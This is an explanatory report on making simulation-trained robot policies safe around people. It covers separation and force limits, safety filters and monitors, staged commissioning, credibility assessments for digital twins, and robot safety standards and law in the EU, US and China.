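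Hospital patients may resemble simulated pedestrians even less than factory workers do. A patient may be pushing a drip stand, be confused or unable to hear the robot, or have fallen with an arm stretched out below the height the robot's laser scanner covers. Warehouse workers can learn how to behave around a robot before their first shift, but a hospital can't rely on training patients and visitors.

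NVIDIA's published workflow for training hospital robots generates many versions of a simulated hospital with different conditions and ends with validation before deployment. A hospital could extend that validation to its own corridors. Staff could play patients with walking frames, drip stands and beds while the robot drives slowly, and lay a dummy on the floor to check that the scanner detects it. Once the robot is in service, the hospital could record how often staff have to help it and compare its near misses with those in the twin, as a factory would.

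## Safeguards that do not depend on the policy

Engineers can let a robot work near people without trusting its policy by putting a simpler layer between the policy and the motors. They verify this layer separately, and it can slow or stop the robot whatever the policy commands. The parts of the layer with rated reliability are called safety functions. For example, a laser scanner can stop the container arm when someone comes too close, without needing to recognise a container. Training with a cost penalty, as in SPiDR, can make dangerous commands rarer, but the scanner must still stop the arm when the policy issues one.

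Even Daniel Scuzzarello of Siemens, which sells simulation software, recommends such a layer. He concedes that simulation cannot reliably anticipate every situation, and told Exame in September 2026 that he wants speed limits, collision prevention, emergency stops and human supervision in real operation. He added that the factory's floors, visibility and shared areas must also be made ready for the robot. He cited PepsiCo as a success, saying it found up to 90% of potential problems virtually before any building work, which would still leave at least 10% undetected at that stage.

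### Keeping a safe distance

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far people are from the robot, and the robot must stop before anyone can reach it. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 calls the shortest permissible distance the protective separation distance:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

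Suppose a person walks towards the container arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. It brakes evenly, so its average speed while braking is 0.5 m/s. The last three terms add up to 0.2 metres. In the engineers' digital twin, however, the arm stops in 0.2 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Real arm, stops in 0.3 s | Twin, stops in 0.2 s |
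|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, S_h | 0.64 m | 0.48 m |
| Robot's movement while reacting, S_r | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's movement while braking, S_s | 0.15 m | 0.10 m |
| Allowances, C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total, S_p | 1.09 m | 0.88 m |

The twin's distance is 0.21 metres too short, which is more than the entire 0.2-metre allowance for late detection and measurement errors. If those errors used up the allowance, the arm would still be moving at about 0.4 m/s when it and the person met. Most of the shortfall comes from the extra distance the person walks while the arm is stopping, so even a small error in stopping time matters.

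Engineers therefore have to measure how the real machine stops from full speed, with the heaviest load and the arm stretched out. They should use the worst result and repeat the test as the brakes wear. The European project COVR published a suitable protocol, *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021). Testers measure the distance left between the robot and an object after a full stop, and report it for every test because it can vary with the obstacle, arm and sensors.

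In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) calculated the distance as 1.17 metres for a KUKA arm moving at up to 1 m/s, with 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. They also assumed even braking, which they call a slight departure from the specification's very conservative demands. Treating the container arm as moving at full speed until it stopped would raise its distance from 1.09 to 1.24 metres.

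The walking speed is also an assumption. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, uses the standard 1.6 m/s for both flat and three-dimensional detection zones. Someone hurrying at 2 m/s would get 0.16 metres further before the arm stopped than someone walking at 1.6 m/s.

Slowing the robot shortens the distance considerably. With the same brakes, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s needs only 0.69 metres. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* that the largest zone is not always the most productive. It allows a high speed, but passers-by enter it more often and stop the robot.

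Researchers used cameras to record where people stood and walked around two working robot cells, then replayed the recordings against several possible safety zones. In one cell, they proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average, although confidentiality agreements prevented them from publishing the full data. The cameras only help a safety engineer choose the zone, so a camera error can lead to a poor proposal, but the existing scanner still protects people.

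### Limiting force and pressure

Some jobs require people and robots to touch. Power and force limiting allows contact if the robot moves slowly enough not to exceed limits for the part of the body it might hit. In a simple model, the body acts as a spring with stiffness k, and the peak force is

F = v √(m k)

where v is the speed at which the two meet. The effective mass m combines the person's mass m_h and the robot's moving mass m_r:

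m = 1 / (1/m_h + 1/m_r)

If the contact covers an area A and the pressure limit is p, the highest permissible speed is

v = p A / √(m k)

Svarny and colleagues calculated the speed limit for their arm hitting someone's chest. They took m_h as 40 kg, m_r as about 12 kg, k as 25,000 newtons per metre, and p as 240 newtons per square centimetre. For a contact area of 1 cm², the limit was 0.50 m/s, and they ran the arm at 0.42 m/s to be cautious. Adding a 5 kg container would lower the limit to about 0.44 m/s. If a corner of the container hit the chest with a contact area of 0.25 cm², the limit would be about 0.11 m/s. An arm that is safe with an empty gripper may therefore be unsafe with a load. This was one of the flaws planted in the virtual robot cells that Huck and colleagues tested.

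A trapped hand is more vulnerable than one that can move away. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) used an energy limit of 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.014 joules for one that might be clamped. For an arm with an effective moving mass of 4 kg, those limits correspond to speeds of about 0.36 and 0.08 m/s.

ISO/TS 15066 does not permit a moving robot to hit someone's head. Svarny and colleagues therefore made their robot arm slow down when a person came near and stop only when the person's head came too close. The arm finished its task faster this way than under the other protective arrangements they tried. Their camera system was not safety-rated, so this was only a demonstration.

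Engineers need to measure contact forces on the real arm because a simulated force can depend on the solver, even when the simulated movement is right. The measuring instrument needs to imitate the stiffness of the body part the arm might touch.

### Protective and emergency stops

Protective stops are automatic, whereas someone usually triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. ISO 10218-2 (2025), the standard for robot cells, has separate clauses for protective, emergency and normal stops, and for monitoring speed, monitoring standstill and preventing unexpected restarts. If a stopped arm restarts when the scanner's view clears, it can injure someone who is freeing a jammed container.

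An emergency button also depends on someone noticing the danger in time. If a supervisor takes one second to press it, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels a metre before it starts to slow down. Supervisors can help by spotting strange behaviour that builds up over minutes, but they cannot replace automatic stops.

### Fallback controllers and barrier functions

Software filters can be more selective than scanners and force limits, because they can check each command from the policy and change only the dangerous ones. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common design that combines a capable but untrusted controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The learned policy serves as the untrusted controller.

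The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. For a wheeled robot whose safe controller brakes, the monitor must switch while the robot still has room to stop before hitting an obstacle. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), the freedom this design gives the policy depends on how much of the recoverable region engineers have proved safe. If their proof covers only part of it, the monitor will interrupt the policy unnecessarily.

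Römer and colleagues built a filter called PACS for policies that output several movements at a time:

1. Software turns the policy's next movements into a path with exact speeds.
2. It adds a braking movement that would stop the arm along the same path.
3. It calculates everywhere the arm and a nearby person could be until the arm stops, allowing for measurement errors and the person's maximum speed.
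4. If the two could not meet, or could meet only below the energy limit, the arm makes the next small movement. Otherwise it follows the last braking movement that passed the check.

The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop. Römer and colleagues tested this on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's hand, and fed a printed model of a face. Across 120 runs with the filter off, the policies completed the task 79% of the time, but every run broke a safety condition. With PACS on, they completed it 80% of the time and broke none. The conditions also covered moving too fast near someone, so a violation did not necessarily mean the arm hit anyone.

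By the rule of three, 120 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 2.5% per run. The mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but it holds only if the person's speed and the measurement errors stay within the assumed limits. The policies had learned from human demonstrations, so the experiment did not test sim-to-real transfer. However, the filter does not depend on how a policy was trained.

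A control barrier function works differently. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's choice:

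minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h

If the container arm must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still, then h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance between them in metres. With α at 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 0.8 m/s when it is 0.9 metres away, and at up to 0.2 m/s when 0.6 metres away.

This simple version assumes that the arm can change speed as fast as the filter requires. If a heavy load limits its braking to 0.5 m/s², an arm moving at 0.8 m/s when the filter first intervenes needs 0.64 metres to stop. It has only 0.4 metres, so it stops 0.24 metres inside the forbidden distance. Engineers can include speed and braking in h, but they then need the real braking figures.

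### Where safeguards fail

A filter gives little protection if it makes the same mistake as the policy. *Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that runs a simulator while the robot operates. For each possible action, it simulates what would happen next if a backup policy took over, repeats this with several disturbances, and uses the worst result. This lets a robot push a box without toppling it, whereas simpler rules might forbid the push. But the paper says that guarantees from barrier functions require information about how much the model may differ from reality.

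If the policy was trained in a twin that lacks the hanging cable and the filter uses the same twin, the policy will swing the arm through the cable and the filter will allow it. A filter based on a learned simulator, such as the one in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), can likewise miss hazards that are absent from its training recordings. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to faults they share, and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. A contact sensor on the arm could detect the cable without a model of the hall.

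Safeguards also fail if the sensors miss someone. Svarny and colleagues warn that their system could misjudge a person's position if something blocked the camera's view. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that formal methods can let a robot keep working about 0.2 metres from a person, but only if the person's pose is measured continuously. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers that distance in an eighth of a second.

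Ordinary object detection is not reliable enough for this purpose. *Why robotics teams need virtual gyms before deployment* (Janiak, 2026) describes work by Janiak's company, SoftServe, on a vision model for forklifts. When trained only on simulator images, the model found 49.4% of the objects in real images. It found 92.8% after SoftServe made the training images look more like the real warehouse. If it missed people at the same rate as objects in general, it would still overlook about one in 14, although a safety system would normally have more than one chance to detect each person.

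Aljalbout and colleagues warn that even a safeguard that works correctly can disrupt a policy trained without it. When Römer and colleagues tried a barrier function on the block-sorting task, it often pushed the arm sideways, away from the person and into positions that did not appear in the demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% with PACS, which slowed the arm without changing its path. The policy received no direct speed readings, so slowing the arm did not give it unfamiliar inputs.

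Removing a filter after training can also make a policy perform worse. In the simulated tests in *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained only with an active filter did markedly worse without one. Developers who train with a filter should therefore keep it active on site.

Frequent stops also give staff a reason to bypass the safeguard. Abi Hana and colleagues tested one warehouse policy that caused more than 20 protective stops per run. If each stop took 30 seconds to clear, the run would lose more than ten minutes, and a team behind schedule might be tempted to cover a scanner or move its boundary. Engineers can reduce that temptation by retraining the policy, moving a walkway or slowing the robot so that it needs a smaller zone. However, Bajrami and colleagues found companies reluctant to change safety arrangements that had already passed acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk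 assessment. A badly chosen zone may therefore stay in place for years.

Stopping a legged robot may itself be dangerous. An industrial arm can usually hold its position with brakes, but a humanoid needs power to balance. The top of a rigid, uniform pole 1.7 metres tall hits the floor at about 7 m/s when the pole tips over, which is a rough estimate of how fast a falling humanoid's head could hit somebody. The robot could crouch before the power goes off, but only if its balance software still works, so this fallback is harder to verify than a brake.

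*Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested filters on a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25 cm gap. With a filter designed only to avoid failure, the robot rarely completed the jump. With one designed to get it across, it often reached the far side but could still fall afterwards, because the filter did not account for what happened next. A filter that also required a safe landing and stability afterwards worked much better. People should stay at least as far from a humanoid as it is tall until engineers have shown that it can stop without falling.

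### Commissioning in stages

Engineers can introduce a new policy gradually, so that people are exposed to it only after the safeguards have passed their own tests. For the container arm, the stages might be:

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Real control logic, simulated arm | The plant's real controllers run the simulated hall while engineers create faults, such as a lost scanner signal | Every fault triggers the correct stop in time |
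| Observation without control | The policy receives live sensor data, but its commands only go into a log | No unexplained dangerous command in 1,000 deliveries |
| Reduced speed | The policy moves the real arm at up to 0.25 m/s, with dummies in place of people | Measured stopping distances and forces stay within the limits |
| Supervised operation | The arm works at its normal speed with a trained person watching | 3,000 deliveries without contact, and an explanation for every protective stop |

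Janiak stresses that a simulation must be connected to the controllers, sensors and safety systems that the robot will use. This can expose a wrongly wired signal or a message that arrives too late, but it cannot measure the real arm's stopping distance because the arm is still simulated. He says that testing a line virtually can shorten commissioning by 30–50%, though this figure comes from a company that sells such work.

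During observation, engineers can see how the policy responds to real lighting, dust and people, but its commands do not move anything, so its errors cannot build up. A policy that would gradually drift towards a shelf may therefore look fine in the log. At reduced speed, the arm follows the policy's commands, so engineers can see such errors develop. Before supervised operation, they also need to raise the speed in steps with the cell empty and measure stopping at every step, because a test at 0.25 m/s does not show how the arm stops at 1 m/s.

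The last stage takes 50 hours at 60 deliveries an hour, which gives 3,000 deliveries. If none involves contact, the rule of three shows only that the contact rate is probably below one in 1,000. This is a sensible check for obvious problems, but it is far too weak to justify switching off the safeguards.

A separate safety layer also saves work when the policy changes. Developers have to test a retrained policy again, but their measurements of the arm's brakes remain valid as long as the arm, its load and its top speed stay the same.

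### What accident records can show

It is unclear whether training in simulation has ever contributed to an injury at work. None of the trials and studies discussed so far includes an official accident investigation, so they cannot show whether investigators have ever named it as a cause.

An accident report might not show what caused the accident. Suppose a report records that the container arm struck a worker who was clearing a jam. Incorrect friction in the simulator might have led to the jam. The scanner might have missed the worker, or a colleague might have switched it off. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the arm's sensor logs, the exact version of the policy, its simulated test results and a record of any changes to the safeguards. If the report records only that a robot struck a worker, nobody can tell afterwards whether the robot ran a learned policy.

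Injury counts also mean little without operating hours. If 1,000 robots each work 2,000 hours in a year and two injuries occur, the rate is one injury per million hours. With only 100 robots, the same two injuries give a rate of one per 100,000 hours. Figures for all industrial robots do not help, because they do not show how many of those robots run policies trained in simulation.

Injury records also leave out dangerous commands that a safeguard stopped. The warehouse policy with more than 20 protective stops per run could have no recorded injuries because its scanner worked. Companies that want to know how well their policies transfer should therefore log each protective stop and near miss with the policy version and the hours worked, and give investigators those logs after an accident.

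## What standards, laws and regulators accept as evidence

There is little accident data on robots trained in simulation, so the people who approve a robot have to rely mainly on tests done before it starts work. If some of those tests are simulated, somebody has to show that the simulation is accurate enough. A credibility assessment is a documented judgement of whether it is accurate enough for one stated decision.

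One of the clearest methods for judging whether a simulation is credible enough to use as evidence comes from medical devices. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published it in 2018 as the standard V&V 40 ("V&V" stands for verification and validation). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, built on it in its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*.

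### The steps of a credibility assessment

Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explained the steps in a webinar on the guidance. A company first states the question it needs to answer, which should be about the real world and more specific than "Is the device safe?" It then states the context of use, which describes how the simulation and other evidence, such as physical tests, will each help answer that question.

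Next, the company rates the model risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence. The company chooses its evidence, sets targets for it, and judges whether meeting them would be enough. After collecting the evidence, it repeats that judgement using the actual results and writes a report that includes the limitations.

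The evidence should cover whether the software solves its equations correctly (verification) and whether those equations describe the real world (validation).

The first edition of NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009 (2008), rated a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and the qualifications of the people involved. The scores make weak points easy to see, but engineers still have to judge what score a particular decision needs.

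### Assessing the container arm's twin

Suppose a scanner stops the container arm when someone comes within 1.2 metres. Engineers have measured the arm's stopping time in a few positions, and want to use the twin to predict it for 5,000 combinations of position, load and speed.

When the arm carries any load up to 5 kilograms and moves at any speed up to 1 m/s, does it always stop before a person walking at 1.6 m/s can reach it?

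**Context of use.** The twin predicts all 5,000 stopping times. The engineers then measure the ten longest on the real arm.

**Model risk.** A wrong answer from the simulation could lead to serious injury. The simulation has a moderate influence on the decision because it determines which stops the engineers test physically, but doesn't replace those tests. If the engineers skipped the tests, its influence would be high and they would need much stronger evidence.

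**Accuracy.** With the same reaction time and allowances as in the earlier calculation of the protective distance, an arm moving at 1 m/s needs

S_p = 0.46 + 2.1 T

where T is the stopping time in seconds and S_p is in metres. The longest predicted stop takes 0.30 seconds, which requires 1.09 metres. The required distance reaches 1.2 metres when T is about 0.352 seconds, so the twin can underestimate the stopping time by at most 52 milliseconds. The engineers set the limit at 40 to leave some margin.

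To verify the simulator, the engineers simulate a block that slows from 1 m/s at 4 m/s². The exact stopping distance is 125 mm. With the update rule described earlier, the simulator gives 121 mm at 120 steps per second and 123 mm at 240. Halving the time step halves the error, as it should with this rule. A larger error, or one that did not shrink, would suggest a programming mistake.

**Validation.** The engineers measure 20 real stops in each of 12 combinations that they did not use to calibrate the twin, including the heaviest load, the highest speed and the arm at full stretch. The worst stop takes 31 milliseconds longer than predicted, which is within the limit and raises the required distance to about 1.16 metres. One stop per combination would have been much weaker evidence. Pathmanathan's example scale for grading validation runs from a single sample to a statistically meaningful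 number.

The report limits the result to loads up to 5 kilograms, speeds up to 1 m/s and brakes in their present condition. The result does not cover whether the scanner detects people or how fast they walk. Retraining the policy would not invalidate the result if the arm stayed within the tested range of movements, loads and speeds. New brakes or a change to the twin's braking model would require new validation.

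The FDA leaves it to companies to show that their models are credible, and its guidance sets no fixed level of credibility. The guidance covers physics-based models and the physics-based parts of hybrid models, but not standalone machine-learning models, such as a learned simulator that predicts what a surgical robot's camera would show.

Retraining a policy inside a medical device can require a new FDA review. Manufacturers can reduce the need for new reviews with a predetermined change control plan, in which they describe future changes and how they will test them. The FDA authorises the plan in advance.

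### The simulator that replaced animal trials

The FDA has already accepted a simulator in place of some animal trials. An artificial pancreas automatically calculates insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes from their glucose readings. In 2008, the FDA agreed that developers could test the dosing programs on the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, instead of on animals, before starting trials in people.

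The simulator solves equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. In simplified form,

change in blood glucose = release by the liver + absorption from food − uptake by the body − loss through the kidneys

Insulin reduces the liver's release of glucose and increases the body's uptake of it. The simulator has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) who respond differently to insulin. Testing a dosing program on all of them is like testing a robot policy across many values of friction.

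The FDA had good reasons to accept the model in place of animal trials. Researchers can check the model against glucose and insulin measurements from human blood. Animals are an imperfect substitute for human patients, and developers still had to run human trials afterwards.

Even so, the original simulator did not fully model how the body responds to low blood sugar, the most immediate danger of too much insulin. Its developers improved this in a 2013 version. Robot simulators have a similar weakness with collisions and falls. The diabetes precedent supports using a well-tested simulation in place of an early stage of physical testing, but not skipping supervised operation on site.

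### What robot standards rate

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the installed application. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine because a bare arm has no gripper, load or workplace. Part 1 excludes medical and healthcare robots. Part 2 covers the complete robot cell, from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal (ISO, 2025). A certificate for the container-handling arm alone therefore does not show that the arm is safe when it moves a sharp-cornered container beside a walkway.

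The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work close to people, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists changes to Part 1, including clearer requirements for safety functions, new requirements for cybersecurity, and a test method for the maximum force of one class of robot.

The standard does not set a pass mark for a learned policy or its simulator. The integrator, the company that installs the robot, has to assess the risks of the whole application, so it would also have to justify any simulated evidence it used. If retraining makes the arm move faster or along a different path, the integrator needs to review the risk assessment.

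Another standard, ISO 13849, rates how reliably a safety function works. It has five performance levels, from a to e, based mainly on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At level d, this probability is between one in ten million and one in a million. For a safety function that works through several parts in sequence, engineers add up the probabilities:

P_total = P_scanner + P_logic + P_brake

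If the scanner contributes 2 in ten million, the logic 1 and the brake 3, the total is 6 in ten million, which falls within level d. To reach that level, the design must also meet requirements for features such as backup circuits and automatic fault detection.

This calculation doesn't apply to the policy, which can choose a dangerous movement even when every component works perfectly. It also doesn't show that the engineers have set the scanner's boundary correctly. In the earlier example, the twin's protective distance was 0.21 metres too short, so a level d scanner would have stopped the arm reliably but too late.

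Vendors' announcements can blur this distinction. Mantis Robotics (2026) says that its MR-1 arm has 47 safety functions, all certified at level d, and calls this a foundation for safe AI robots "everywhere". The certificate is useful evidence about those functions, but it does not measure how often a policy running on the arm would drop a part or trigger a stop.

Manufacturing also has a standard for digital twins, ISO 23247, published in 2021. It provides a common vocabulary and framework for representing equipment, materials and people and exchanging data about them. It sets no numerical limits on accuracy, so a company could follow it and still have the wrong friction or stopping time in its twin. Complying with it therefore cannot replace a credibility assessment.

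### Robots that can fall over

Neither part of ISO 10218 was written for a robot that needs power to stay upright. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by BSI (the British standards body), ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots.

ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*) will cover two-legged, four-legged and wheeled industrial robots that could become unstable without power. It had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, so its requirements can still change. The draft excludes medical robots, exoskeletons and workplaces open to the public, which means a humanoid in a hospital corridor would need a different standard. ISO plans a separate Part 2 for installed applications.

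The group drafting an ISO safety standard for humanoid robots aims to publish it in about May 2028, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the automation trade association A3 and is cited in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Until then, a factory can enclose its humanoids, as a car-parts plant does by keeping Agility's robots inside a Plexiglas cage, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*.

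### European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines, including those from foreseeable misuse. According to EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency, they must also prepare the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment, which checks the machine against the legal requirements. If they rely on a digital twin, they therefore have to show that it is valid.

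The regulation requires physical tests in some cases. Manufacturers generally have to test lifting machinery with 1.25 times its maximum load while it stands still and 1.1 times while it moves. A warehouse robot that lifts 600-kilogram shelves would probably need tests with 750 and 660 kilograms, whatever its simulation predicted. For the stability of lifting machinery, the regulation requires only "appropriate verification methods", which gives manufacturers more scope to use simulation.

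The regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This would include a camera system that stops a robot arm when it sees a person and keeps learning during use, but a control policy that only moves containers would not need assessment on these grounds. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the rule applies to a safety camera whose neural network stays fixed after training.

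Under EU law, machines without self-evolving safety systems must still meet the general safety requirements. Errors in a machine's control logic must not create hazards, and parts it is holding must not fall, so a dropped container is a safety matter as well as a failed delivery.

Retraining counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. Suppose a factory retrains the container arm to work faster, which the manufacturer did not plan for, and the higher speed requires an extra scanner connected to the safety controller. That would probably be a substantial modification, and the factory would take on the manufacturer's duties for the change.

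A manufacturer that planned for the machine to evolve has to cover the foreseeable hazards in its original risk assessment. Changing only the digital twin does not modify the machine, but it can undermine the evidence behind that assessment.

The European Union also requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must keep data on the safety software's decisions available for one year. These records are meant to show authorities that a machine complies. Accident investigators would also need the version of the robot's control policy, which the records might not include if the policy is not part of the safety software.

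The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, so that it treats machines differently from medical devices. Most of the act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports in its own *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

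Medical devices stay directly under the AI Act, and the Act's duties for high-risk AI in these devices apply from 2 August 2028. A type of device already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption does not mention retraining, so the maker of a surgical robot would have to judge whether a new control policy counts as a significant design change.

The European Union also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety function. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for automation or better performance do not count, so the container arm's policy probably has no safety function under this definition, even though the arm could injure someone.

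The amended act also makes it easier to test high-risk AI in real conditions, subject to safeguards. Each member state can decide whether to allow such testing for machinery. These rules give developers more chances to collect physical evidence, but do not specify when a simulation could replace it.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises companies to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until the EU publishes harmonised ones, and to take the state of science and technology into account to avoid liability. A company that knows about published differences between simulated and real violation rates would find it harder to defend relying on the simulated rates alone.

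### The United States and China

The United States has no federal safety regulation specifically for workplace robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration applies general rules, such as those on machine guarding and the employer's duty to provide a safe workplace. Voluntary industry standards provide much of the detail. The previous edition of ISO 10218 became the US standard R15.06, and RoboticsTomorrow reported in February 2025 that work on a new version was under way.

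ANSI describes a separate series for mobile robots, R15.08. Its third part (2026) covers the responsibilities of companies that use the robots, so an employer can't leave safety entirely to the supplier. These standards give no general permission to replace physical tests with simulated ones.

China is developing standards quickly as its production grows. It made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). In March, it presented a national system of standards for humanoids covering their whole life cycle, including safety and ethics (Kommersant, *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов*, 2026). The industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard in December, with rules on privacy, accountability and emotional dependence. These announcements do not address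 when a company can use simulated safety tests or what it must do after retraining a robot.

Chinese specialists also developed an international standard for testing how well legged robots move. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reports that the tests include stairs, slopes and obstacles and should be as close as possible to real use. The test results could help check a simulator, but a robot that does well in the tests may still be dangerous to people nearby.

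### Whether regulators should accept more simulation

The best argument for accepting more simulated evidence is that physical tests can cover only a small part of what a robot might do. Measuring 20 stops in each of the container arm's 5,000 combinations, at one stop a minute, would take 69 days without a break. If every retrained policy needed months of physical testing, companies might leave known faults in place. Some tests would also be too dangerous to run with real people.

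The main argument against accepting simulation as evidence is that a simulation can look well validated and still be wrong about safety. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the robot succeeded about equally often in simulation and reality but broke safety conditions far more often in reality, so a company that compared only success rates would have reported an excellent match.

Companies also have an incentive to present their own simulators favourably, and their justifications can be weak. When the FDA published its draft guidance, it wrote that submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for why a model is credible (Lenz, 2022, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*).

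Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can check the simulation in the situations that the decision depends on. Engineers can measure a robot's stopping time under the worst conditions, so regulators have good reason to accept a validated prediction for positions between the measured ones. A simulated injury rate deserves much less trust because it depends on how workers will behave in a rare emergency, which nobody can measure in the same way.

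An independent assessor could make the check harder to game by choosing the physical tests after the company submits its predictions. If the assessor picked 60 of the container arm's 5,000 combinations at random and the twin was accurate enough in all 60, the twin would probably be wrong in no more than about 5% of the total. With 20 stops per combination, the tests would take 20 hours. Because the twin could still be wrong in up to 250 combinations, the assessor should also test the combinations where a late stop seems most likely.
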